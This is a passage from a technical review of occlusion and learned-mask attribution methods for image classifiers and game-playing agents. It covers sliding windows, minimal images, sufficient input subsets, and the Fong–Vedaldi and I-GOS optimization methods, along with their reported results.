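Huber and colleagues tested how window size affects occlusion maps for a network that plays Atari video games. They tried patches from 1 to 10 pixels wide on ten situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man, in frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They scored the maps by insertion, combining results for several target scores and fills. Single black pixels scored best, at 6.76, and the best score for 2-pixel patches was 2.33. No patch larger than 2 pixels made the top five. The single-pixel maps took about 11 seconds each and the 2-pixel maps 2.8 seconds. They used 2-pixel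 patches in their main tests because they had limited each map to three seconds.

These results for single pixels may not carry over to photographs. Objects in Atari games are only a few pixels across, and most of the games have backgrounds close to black, so one black pixel can erase a noticeable part of an object. The insertion test also restored 84 pixels at a time in order of importance, which probably favours finely detailed maps.

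No choice of window size or stride solves the problem of the two seals, because a window that covers one leaves the other visible.

### A soft blur for game-playing agents

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) adapted occlusion to agents, which are networks that take a game frame as input and select an action. These agents have two outputs, an actor that scores each possible action and a critic that estimates future reward.

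They were concerned that a grey square adds colours and edges of its own, so they blurred a small area instead. The fill is a blurred copy of the frame, and the mask is close to 1 everywhere except in a soft round spot, where it falls to near 0 at the centre. The frames were 80 by 80 pixels, and the standard deviation was 5 pixels for the spot and 3 for the blur. If the spot covers the ball in Pong, the ball's pixels spread out and its position becomes less certain. Blurring a plain area changes nothing, so this method cannot assign importance to one.

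For the actor, importance is half the sum of the squared changes in the actions' raw scores. If three actions score 2, 1 and 0, and blurring changes them to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the importance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. For the critic, it is half the squared change in the estimated reward. Greydanus and colleagues computed one value every 5 pixels, so each frame has 256 positions and a video of 2,000 frames needs 512,000 runs.

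The Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that its opponent could not return. Just before this shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the shot, it highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent's memory may have held the ball's position from earlier frames. If so, the ball could matter a great deal and still be missing from the map.

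The researchers got firmer evidence from an experiment in which they knew which agents had been given hints. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values there. Both kinds of agent played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. In a survey, 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, and judged which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35.5% without the maps to 58.1% with them.

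Huber and colleagues found a fault in the formula for the actor. It adds up changes over all actions, so it responds to any general disturbance of the output. They tested the maps by replacing the agent's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that describes what the agent has learned should change as soon as the output layer is random, but the blur maps changed little. Measuring only the agent's chosen action made the maps depend much more on that layer, while using black circles instead of blur made no real difference.

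Huber and colleagues also point out that many agents produce numbers that combine how good the situation is with how good one action is compared with the others. A map of such a number often highlights the on-screen score, which is a good indicator of how the game is going but doesn't help in choosing a move. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), local-blur maps of an ordinary agent similarly highlighted the score and the area just in front of the player, while maps of an agent with a built-in attention mechanism followed the path it was about to take.

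A claim about an agent's strategy needs to be tested further by changing the game. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier finding that researchers had tested only 7% of such claims by experiment. They trained agents on Breakout with four learning algorithms and added up the importance of all the pixels in each object. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60% of the total importance for DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the points display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The main maps came from a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, but the local-blur method also showed the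 heavy reliance on bricks.

### Windows that follow motion

The simplest way to apply occlusion to video is to cover a fixed block, the same square in a run of frames. If a diver moves through the picture, the block covers the diver in one frame and the background in the next. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, made the window follow the movement. They used optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between one frame and the next:

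1. Place a grid of points on the first frame, 8 pixels apart. A frame of 112 by 112 pixels has 14 × 14 = 196 points.
2. Cover a 16-pixel square around each point.
3. In each later frame, move the point by the optical flow and cover the square around its new position. Stop if the point leaves the picture.
4. Join each of the 196 resulting tubes to the three others whose motion is most similar, so that one mask can cover several parts of the same person.
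5. Run the network once for each joined mask and build the map from the scores.

They also tried a shortcut that uses the gradient. If covering a region changes the input only a little, then

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + gradient · (x′ − x)

so one forward and one backward pass can estimate the effect of every mask. This gives up black-box access, and the assumption of a small change is doubtful for a mask that hides a whole person. In this version they also filled each region with average values from its surroundings.

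The following results are for the R3D network on UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions. The pointing score is the share of hits on the person performing the action, measured on the part of the collection with boxes drawn around people.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | 0.160 | 0.585 | 0.522 | 4.8 |
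| Window that follows motion | 0.158 | 0.646 | 0.682 | 0.7 |
| Gradient shortcut | 0.193 | 0.621 | 0.763 | 0.3 |

Following the motion improved insertion and pointing but barely changed deletion. Insertion minus deletion was 0.424 for the fixed block, 0.482 for the moving window without joined tubes, and 0.489 with them, so joining the tubes contributed little. The comparison does not isolate the effect of following the motion, because the fixed block covered only half of the frames and the moving window could cover all of them. The advantage also varied, and on another collection, Kinetics-700, the fixed block had a slightly better insertion score for one of the two networks (0.378 against 0.369).

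### Occlusion combined with augmentation

A picture with a grey square in it differs from the photographs a network was trained on, so a drop in the score may reflect the strange input more than the missing content. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, 2023) addresses this problem with augmentation, the random rotations, shifts and colour changes that engineers apply to training pictures. Because networks are trained on pictures with such changes, the method uses them to compare many versions of the covered picture with many versions of the original.

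They make a set of augmented copies of the original and record the network's features for each one, just before the final step that computes class scores. They then find the few directions that best summarise this set of features. For each window position they do the same with copies of the covered picture. The importance of the window is

r = 1 − (sum of the squared cosines of the smallest angles between the two sets of directions)

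If each set contains one direction, r is 0 when the directions coincide, 0.75 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 when they are perpendicular. Each pixel's value is the sum of r over the windows that hid it, and a final step rescales the map.

The number of forward passes grows with the number of copies. Ten copies at 441 positions would take 4,410 passes, plus ten for the original. Valois and colleagues reduce the number of positions by picking them at random, with a higher chance where the gradient is large, and discarding windows that overlap too much, so the method needs both features and gradients. The map measures change in the features as a whole and doesn't target a particular class. In the car photograph, where features and class probability depended on different parts, such a map might highlight the text as well as the wheel.

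### A plain sliding window in 2026

Researchers still use the plain sliding window as a quick check. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained networks under penalties for using many layers or many filters per layer. They expected networks with few layers to rely on evidence scattered across the picture. Their pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, so it was practical to use a 5-pixel window at stride 1, which takes 28 × 28 = 784 passes per picture. They averaged over overlapping windows as described above.

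In two example pictures, networks under a heavy penalty on layers relied on scattered evidence, while less restricted networks relied on parts such as a dog's face. Measurements on 103 pictures gave weaker support for this pattern. The maps also became more scattered under the penalty on filters, and having fewer layers made only a small difference among networks of equal accuracy. The window may also have made pale features look less important than they were. It added a little noise and then cut off extreme values, which set pixels darker than average to the average colour but left moderately bright ones almost unchanged.

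## Minimal images, 2014 to 2021

A sliding window measures how much the score drops when one piece of the picture is missing. Other experiments remove as much of the picture as possible while the network, or a person, still gets the answer right. The remaining region is enough for a correct answer and cannot shrink any further.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for minimal images for a network that sorts photographs into 205 types of scene. They divided a correctly classified picture into segments, then repeatedly removed the segment whose absence lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the picture. This greedy search takes the best single step each time and never goes back. With 30 segments, it needs at most 30 + 29 + ... + 1 = 465 forward passes, while testing every combination would take over a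 billion.

When Zhou and colleagues used hand-outlined objects as the segments, the minimal image still contained the bed for 87% of bedrooms, a wall for 28% and a window for 21%. It contained bookcases for 96% of bookstores and paintings for 81% of art galleries. They conclude that the network recognises scenes largely by their objects, although its training labels named only scenes. The bed's size alone is unlikely to explain why it remained, since walls are usually large too.

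### The smallest crop that people recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest recognisable pieces of ten greyscale pictures, each showing a different kind of object. They used a tree search:

1. Show people a patch of the picture. If at least half of them name the object, continue.
2. Make five reduced versions of the patch: four crops that are 20% smaller, one from each corner, and one copy with 20% lower resolution.
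3. Show each version to new people, and repeat from step 2 for every version that at least half of them recognise.
4. If people recognise a patch but none of its five reduced versions, record it as a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image.

About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 patches online. Each person saw only one patch from each picture, so nobody could recognise a small patch because they had already seen a larger one.

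Recognition usually fell sharply when a minimal image was reduced slightly. Slides from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) show a minimal image that 93% of people recognised and a slightly reduced version that only 3% did. The slides also report an average of 16.9 minimal images per class, so people can recognise an object from many different pieces of it.

Ullman and colleagues measured the fall as the difference in recognition rate between a minimal image and its least recognisable reduced version. The average fall was 0.57. They then tested computer models, including a deep convolutional network, on minimal images and their reduced versions. In this comparison, recognition fell by 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models, which were also worse at recognising the minimal images. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

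### Crops that differ by a pixel

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks also show sharp drops in recognition. A computer can test far more crops than people can, so instead of using a tree search, they cut out every square region of a given size. They enlarged each region to fit the network, recorded whether the correct class was among the five most probable, and compared the result with those for close neighbours.

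They call a region a fragile recognition image if a tiny change to it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. They define the change in two ways:

- A shift moves the region by one pixel.
- A shrink makes its sides two pixels shorter and keeps it inside the original boundary.

A region is loosely fragile if at least one such change flips the result, and strictly fragile if all of them do. For example, a region is loosely fragile under shifts if moving it left produces an error but moving it right does not. Strict fragility under shrinking most closely matches a human minimal image.

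The grid takes a lot of computation. In a picture of 500 by 375 pixels, a square region with sides 20% of the shorter edge (75 pixels) has 425 × 300 = 127,500 positions, and each position requires a forward pass. Srivastava and colleagues needed about five minutes per picture on eight graphics processors.

They tested three networks on 500 ImageNet pictures, and ResNet was the most fragile. When a region's side was 80% of the picture's shorter edge (64% of the area of a square picture), almost 2% of regions were loosely fragile under shrinking. When the side was 20% of the shorter edge (4% of the area of a square picture), almost 8% were. About 0.4% of these smaller regions were strictly fragile.

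Earlier work had shown that networks can change their answer when an object moves slightly. To test whether this explained the fragile regions, Srivastava and colleagues used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They enlarged its pooling areas, where the network keeps only each filter's strongest response and discards its position. For 12-pixel pictures on a black background, the share of one-pixel moves that changed the label fell from 75% to 10%. But about 65% of 12-pixel crops still changed label when the crop moved by one pixel. Moving a crop removes one line of pixels and adds another, so its content changes as well as its position.

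The changes affected people much less than they affected the networks. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 fragile regions to one group of 20 people and the altered versions to another. The two groups' success rates differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points, while the networks' confidence differed by 56. On six of Ullman's pictures, at the same region size, the networks had an average of 13.4 minimal images per picture and people had 5.3. The two sets overlapped by less than 6%, and many of the networks' regions were mostly background.

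### Letting the network choose its own crops

Ullman used crops on which people had failed, while Srivastava used crops on which networks had failed. Either choice makes the group that wasn't used to select the crops look less sensitive. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated Ullman's search with a network instead of people.

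Funke and colleagues used BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 whose final features each depend on a 33-by-33-pixel square, so it can process very small crops. Starting from the whole picture, they made smaller and coarser versions and kept the one with the highest probability for the correct class. They repeated this until that probability was below 50% for every reduced version.

Funke and colleagues found that on Ullman's pictures, the network's probability fell by an average of 0.99 at the last step. They measured the fall to the best reduced version, which is a stricter test than measuring it to the worst, as Ullman did. The drop was also large on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The network's recognition therefore fell at least as sharply as people's, and the remaining difference was in which crops were minimal. Funke and colleagues add that, by Ullman's reasoning, people's poor performance on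 crops chosen by a machine would mean that people lack features "critical for recognition".

The figure of 0.99 is a fall in one network's probability, while 0.71 is a fall in the share of people who answered correctly. If each person's recognition fails suddenly but at a slightly different size, the average across people will fall more gradually. The network's search was also greedy, while Ullman's followed every recognisable patch.

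In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) found sharp drops in confidence with a different design. They trained 16 networks on small greyscale pictures, one for each patch size from 32 pixels down to 2. Each network scored every patch of its size and used the highest score for each class. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between one size and the next. Some of that decline may reflect differences between the separately trained networks.

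### Sufficient input subsets

A crop has to be a single square, but the evidence may be scattered. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, allow any set of input features, such as pixels, words or letters of DNA. They choose a threshold τ for the target score f and look for separate groups of features, called sufficient input subsets, that meet three conditions:

- Each subset, kept alone, gives a score of at least τ.
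- No smaller part of a subset does.
- With all the subsets hidden, the score is below τ.

Finding such subsets exactly would take too long, so they use a greedy procedure that needs only black-box access:

1. Try hiding each remaining feature in turn. Remove the one whose loss leaves the highest score, and repeat until nothing is left.
2. Put the features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches τ. These features form the first subset.
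3. Hide that subset for good and start again with the other features. Stop when they score below τ together.

Suppose the picture of two equally clear seals scores 0.9 if at least one seal is visible and 0 otherwise, and τ is 0.7. The search can remove the background and one seal without lowering the score, so it removes the other seal last, and that seal becomes the first subset. The second round finds the seal removed earlier, and the search then stops.

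Step 1 continues after the score falls below τ because the score may recover later. The result meets the second condition only approximately. Removing any single feature makes the subset insufficient, but the search may have missed a smaller subset elsewhere. Carter and colleagues replace each hidden feature with its average value in the data. If the input made up entirely of these averages scores τ or more, the method returns nothing.

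Finding the first subset takes p(p + 1)/2 forward passes for p features. That is 307,720 passes for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, and it would be about 1.26 billion for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The subsets showed differences between networks of similar accuracy. For pictures of the digit 4, a convolutional network relied on short connected strokes, while a simpler fully connected network relied on pixels spread over the whole digit. Subsets from one network were usually not sufficient for the other. In one beer review, the method found three separate groups of words, each enough for a network to predict a high aroma rating.

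### Overinterpretation

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to photographs. They say a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people.

On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 scattered dots, was on average enough for 99% confidence. Four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, against 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for whole pictures. The accuracy of one network design, ResNet18, hardly changed:

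| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The last two rows come from networks trained from scratch on the reduced images. Carter and colleagues take the 95.0% as evidence that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the dataset, not just a quirk of the first network. But the search kept the pixels that best supported the first network's answer, which was usually right, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the class. A new network could learn from those positions, but not from the positions of randomly chosen pixels.

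Without retraining, the pixel subsets transferred poorly between networks. A second ResNet18, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly. This suggests that searching through so many combinations of pixels partly finds peculiarities of one network, which had never been trained on images that were 95% blank.

For ImageNet pictures, which have far more pixels, Carter and colleagues used the gradient to rank pixels and removed them in batches. On average, 9% of the picture was enough for 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, the surviving pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. Across 1,000 pictures, the surviving pixels clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign of heavy reliance on backgrounds. The search method may account for some of this clustering. On CIFAR-10,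 the gradient version also favoured the edges, unlike the original search. The original search did find a cluster along the bottom border for one network, but this came from the way it broke ties.

The size of a sufficient subset seems to be related to accuracy. Wrongly classified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. Randomly blanking 20% of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger. It also raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by one percentage point.

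### Many sufficient regions in one picture

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) counted the sufficient regions in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the other patches were replaced with black or heavy blur.

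They used beam search, which follows several candidates at once. The search starts with the 15 patches that an existing attribution map ranks highest. In each round it extends every candidate with each of 15 further patches, runs the network on the 225 results and keeps the best 15. Building candidates of ten patches takes about 2,000 forward passes.

Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough for 80% of the pictures. Ten patches chosen from the maps of Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and late feature maps, or I-GOS, which optimizes a mask using gradients, were enough for only about 50%.

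The number of separate regions in a typical picture is less clear. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions that share no patches, but they also report that 79% of pictures had only one such region, 15% had two and 3% had three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2. The second set of figures suggests that multiple separate regions exist but are uncommon at this coarse resolution. Allowing two regions to share one patch raises the number.

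When several regions of a picture are each sufficient for the network to classify it, showing people more than one region helps them predict the network's scores. Shitole and colleagues drew the regions as a graph, showing the network's confidence for each region and for the same region with patches removed. They asked people which of two partly covered pictures would get the higher score. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while single maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

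### From the minimal region to the whole picture

A minimal region is evidence about what a network can use, but given the whole picture, the network may combine that region with others or rely mainly on different ones. Murray and Gold made the same objection to Bubbles. Ullman and colleagues similarly acknowledge that losing a feature that is essential in a minimal image has little effect in the full picture, where other features can replace it.

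Although networks can succeed with small regions, the arrangement of parts can still matter a great deal, depending on the pictures. To test whether networks only add up local clues, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach*, shuffled the positions of a network's local features before a second network combined them. Accuracy fell sharply for sketches but only slightly for photographs of animals.

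Farahat and colleagues also adapted Ullman's tree search, following every correctly classified corner crop until the network failed. Their networks were convolutional, like nearly all the image classifiers in this line of work. Convolutional networks build features from small neighbourhoods, so their minimal region sizes may not hold for vision transformers, a newer design that can compare distant parts of an image from the first layer.

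## Masks found by optimization, 2017

Greedy search and beam search test candidate regions one after another, so they are practical only when an image is divided into a few regions. Fong and Vedaldi instead used optimization to improve a single mask over a few hundred small steps, a method usually called meaningful perturbation. Each mask value can be anything from 0 to 1, so the target score changes smoothly with the mask, and the network's gradient shows how to adjust all the values at once.

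### Deletion and preservation objectives

Let x be the picture, m the mask, f the target score and Φ(x, m) the masked picture. In the deletion game, the best mask is the one that minimizes

λ × (sum of 1 − m over the mask) + f(Φ(x, m))

The first term measures how much the mask removes, and the second is the score that remains. Without the first term, removing the whole picture would be a perfect solution. In the preservation game, the best mask minimizes

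λ × (sum of m over the mask) − f(Φ(x, m))

This penalizes whatever the mask keeps and rewards a high score.

The number λ sets the penalty for the area removed, and the region the optimization selects can depend on it. In the invented dog photograph, removing the face (a quarter of the picture) lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, and removing the face and body (half the picture) lowers it to 0.1. If the penalty for removing the whole picture is 0.6, the totals are 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 for the face and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40 for the face and body, so the optimization selects the larger region. If the penalty is 1, the totals are 0.55 and 0.60, so it selects the face alone.

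### The full objective

Fong and Vedaldi found that the plain deletion objective often produces masks that exploit quirks of the network. Their full version minimizes

λ₁ × (sum of 1 − m) + λ₂ × (sum of |∇m|^β) + average over random shifts of f(Φ(shifted x, M))

where M is the small mask m enlarged to the size of the picture.

The area penalty, λ₁, stops the mask from removing everything. Its standard value is 0.0001 per cell, so removing all 784 cells of a 28 by 28 mask adds a penalty of only 0.078. This is small compared with a probability near 1, and the penalty matters most once the score is already low.

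The second term, the total-variation penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to the power β, and so prevents fine-grained patterns. With the standard values λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, a checkerboard of kept and removed cells has 1,512 full jumps and a penalty of about 15, far more than any drop in probability could offset. A solid block of 10 by 10 removed cells has 40 jumps and a penalty of 0.4. Spreading each jump over five equal steps makes its penalty 25 times smaller, since 5 × 0.2³ = 0.04, so the term also encourages soft edges.

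The random shifts, or jitter, move the picture slightly under the mask, so a pattern that lowers the score only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels stops working.

### The procedure

The standard settings are for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier:

1. Start with a circular mask in the centre of the picture. Choose the smallest circle that achieves 99% of the drop in score caused by blurring the whole picture.
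2. Enlarge the 28 by 28 mask eightfold, to 224 by 224, and smooth it with a Gaussian blur of standard deviation 5.
3. Shift the picture by a random whole number of pixels from 0 to 3.
4. Blur the picture according to the mask. The standard deviation of the blur at each pixel is 10 × (1 − m), so a kept pixel stays sharp, a removed pixel gets the full blur of 10, and a pixel with m = 0.5 gets a blur of 5.
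5. Run the network, add the penalties to the target probability, and use a backward pass to find how the total depends on each mask value.
6. Adjust the mask with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 300 steps. The attribution map is 1 − m.

The blur formula printed in the paper has m in place of 1 − m, which would blur the pixels that the mask keeps.

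A map takes about 300 forward and 300 backward passes, plus a few to find the starting circle. Fong and Vedaldi compare this with 5,000 samples for LIME. LIME hides random combinations of segments and produces a coarser map, but it needs only black-box access.

### Adversarial masks

An adversarial example is a picture with a small, carefully chosen change that people may not notice but that makes a network give a wrong answer. The usual way to find one is to follow the network's gradient towards a lower score for the correct class, which is also how the deletion game finds a mask. An optimizer can therefore lower the score by adding a misleading pattern while leaving the object in place.

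Fong and Vedaldi show two such masks. The first was optimized on a photograph of a cup, with both penalties at a tenth of their standard strength. It had elaborate swirls along the rim, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the picture. The second was optimized on another photograph, with the standard penalties but a constant colour as its fill. It left a pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, so the penalties alone did not prevent the problem. Constant colours and noise make it easy to create sharp contrasts, which is why Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur.

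A more detailed mask gives the optimizer more ways to change the score through artifacts rather than by hiding relevant parts of the image. A full-size mask for a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 values, and small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the score. The 28 by 28 mask has only 784 values, and enlarging and smoothing it rules out pixel-sized patterns. But a coarse mask cannot follow the outlines of thin objects.

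These remedies make the masks look sensible, but the masks still depend heavily on the settings. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the blur, the number of steps and the random starting mask on 1,735 ImageNet images, using GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and robust versions of both, trained to resist small adversarial changes. A stronger blur made the masks noisier and more scattered for the ordinary ResNet, but smoother and more compact for the robust one.

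The optimization settled within about 10 steps on the robust networks, while maps for the ordinary networks varied greatly with the number of steps. This suggests that adversarial patterns still affect the standard masks, although masks may also be easier to optimize on robust networks for other reasons.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the circular starting mask strongly biases the result towards one type of explanation. Random starting masks avoid this bias, but then the map changes with the random seed. Much of this instability doesn't show up in average test scores. Changing the seed barely affected the average insertion score, while changing the number of steps affected it 74 times as much.

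### What the learned masks showed

If a mask works only because of its exact pattern, a simplified version should fail. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 ImageNet pictures by smoothing their masks further and applying a threshold so that each pixel was either kept or removed. They had optimized the masks with blur as the fill, but the simplified masks also lowered GoogLeNet's score quickly with a constant colour or noise. This is good evidence that the masks covered regions that matter for the network's prediction.

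Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether the regions were small. For each attribution method, they drew boxes around the most important parts of the map, blurred the picture inside each box, and found the smallest box that suppressed the score by a given amount. On average, their method needed the smallest boxes to suppress the score by 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The test favours their method somewhat, because it uses the same kind of blur as the optimization.

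Editing a picture by hand can show which of two conflicting attribution maps is right. For a photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop, which passes a class signal backwards through the network, highlighted the back bumper. Covering the bumper raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering the region the learned mask selected lowered it sharply. The same kind of check confirmed that the spoon mattered more than the jar in the "chocolate sauce" picture.

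Animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so Fong and Vedaldi used the masks to test this. They measured the average mask value around labelled eyes and feet in 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes. Eyes had lower values than feet in every class, meaning the masks removed the eyes more strongly. The difference varied widely. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. The central starting circle may account for part of the difference, since feet are often near the bottom of a picture.

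Masks for adversarial pictures looked abnormal. A classifier trained on the masks distinguished clean pictures from adversarial ones with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial pictures restored the network's original answer 40.6% of the time, presumably because blurring the right region destroyed the adversarial pattern.

For localisation, Fong and Vedaldi used a variant with a stronger area penalty. As their supplementary materials explain, it minimizes the scores of several classes together, here the top five. They tried three ways of choosing the threshold for drawing a box around the object, on about 50,000 ImageNet pictures:

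| Localisation error (%) | Threshold on map value | Threshold on share of total | Threshold on mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned masks | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |

The learned masks clearly beat occlusion, but the much cheaper gradient maps came close and were better with one of the thresholds.

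The pointing game on about 20,000 COCO pictures went the other way:

| Pointing accuracy (%) | All pictures | Difficult pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 28.2 |
| Learned masks | 37.5 | 30.6 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 44.5 | 36.5 |
| Occlusion with blurred circles | 45.4 | 37.5 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 51.0 | 42.0 |

Fong and Vedaldi found that their masks failed on very small objects, which they blame on the area and total-variation penalties. The test also needs a single highest point, and a mask that removes a whole region evenly has no clear peak. They take the strong result for blurred circles as support for using blur. That result also means that anyone who only wants to locate the most important spot may do better with the older method, which needs no gradients.

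### I-GOS and better minima

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum and miss a much lower point elsewhere. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) point out that the deletion game is unusual because we already know one point where the target score is close to its minimum, the mask that is 0 everywhere and blurs the whole picture. Their method, I-GOS, uses this to choose a better descent direction.

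At each step, I-GOS scales the current mask down towards 0 in 20 stages, computes the gradient at each stage, and averages the results:

direction = average over s = 1 to 20 of the gradient of f(Φ(x, (s/20) × m)) with respect to m

Averaging gradients along a path like this is called integrated gradients. Suppose there is only one mask value, and lowering it from 1 to 0.9 reduces the score from 0.90 to 0.85. Lowering it to 0.8 raises the score to 0.88, and from there the score falls steadily to 0. Ordinary gradient descent stops at 0.9, where the slope is zero. The score still falls on average between 0.9 and 0, so I-GOS keeps lowering the mask value. The area and total-variation penalties use their ordinary gradients, which prevents the mask from shrinking to 0 everywhere.

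Qi and colleagues also added a line search, which tries a large step first and shrinks it until the objective falls enough. At each of the 20 stages, they added different random noise to the picture so that a mask cannot depend on one exact set of pixel values.

At the same penalty settings, I-GOS reached a lower total than Fong and Vedaldi's optimizer in all three comparisons, for instance 0.374 against 0.486. It was also faster, taking about 13 steps and 6 seconds per picture, while the older method took 14 to 17 seconds for 500 steps on the same graphics card.

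The following scores are averages over 5,000 ImageNet pictures for VGG19, a 19-layer classifier. Removing one component of I-GOS at a time shows what each contributes:

| Method | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
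| I-GOS without total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| I-GOS with a fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion score improves slightly but the insertion score gets much worse. We should expect this from an adversarial mask, because pixels that merely disrupt the network do not reveal the object when shown alone. Noise matters a great deal for the detailed mask but hardly at all for the coarse one. Insertion scores also give a fairer comparison with other methods, because I-GOS directly minimizes something close to the deletion score.

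Qi and colleagues report that I-GOS usually works badly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. They found that some labelled objects in the pointing game had very low scores, which hurt both I-GOS and the older method and may be another reason for the weak COCO result. Beam search, which is practical on a 7 by 7 grid, found small sufficient regions at that resolution for far more pictures than I-GOS did, so the better direction does not guarantee the best mask.

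### Deletion and insertion together

A mask can destroy a prediction without covering all the evidence for it. Qi and colleagues suggest that in a picture of a daddy longlegs, breaking each of the thin legs may be enough to lower the network's confidence. The broken pieces alone would not let the network recognise the animal.

Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020), in *iGOS++*, therefore optimize for deletion and insertion together. They use a deletion mask D and an insertion mask E, and multiply them to get the final mask M. The objective is

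f(Φ(x, D)) − f(Φ(x, 1 − E)) + f(Φ(x, M)) − f(Φ(x, 1 − M)) + penalties

The positive terms reward a low score when the important pixels are missing, and the negative terms reward a high score when only those pixels are visible.

They also changed the total-variation penalty to multiply each difference between neighbouring mask values by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the difference in colour between the corresponding pixels and σ is a constant. If the colours match, the weight is 1. If they differ by 2σ, the weight is about 0.02. Changes in the mask are therefore penalized less along the edges of objects than in the middle of a uniform surface.

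*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a review by the same research group, reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% for 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 masks. The gain was smaller for 7 by 7 masks, from 66% to 73%. The group also checks that the blurred picture brings the network's confidence close to 0, because weaker blurs in earlier work left too much of the object recognisable.

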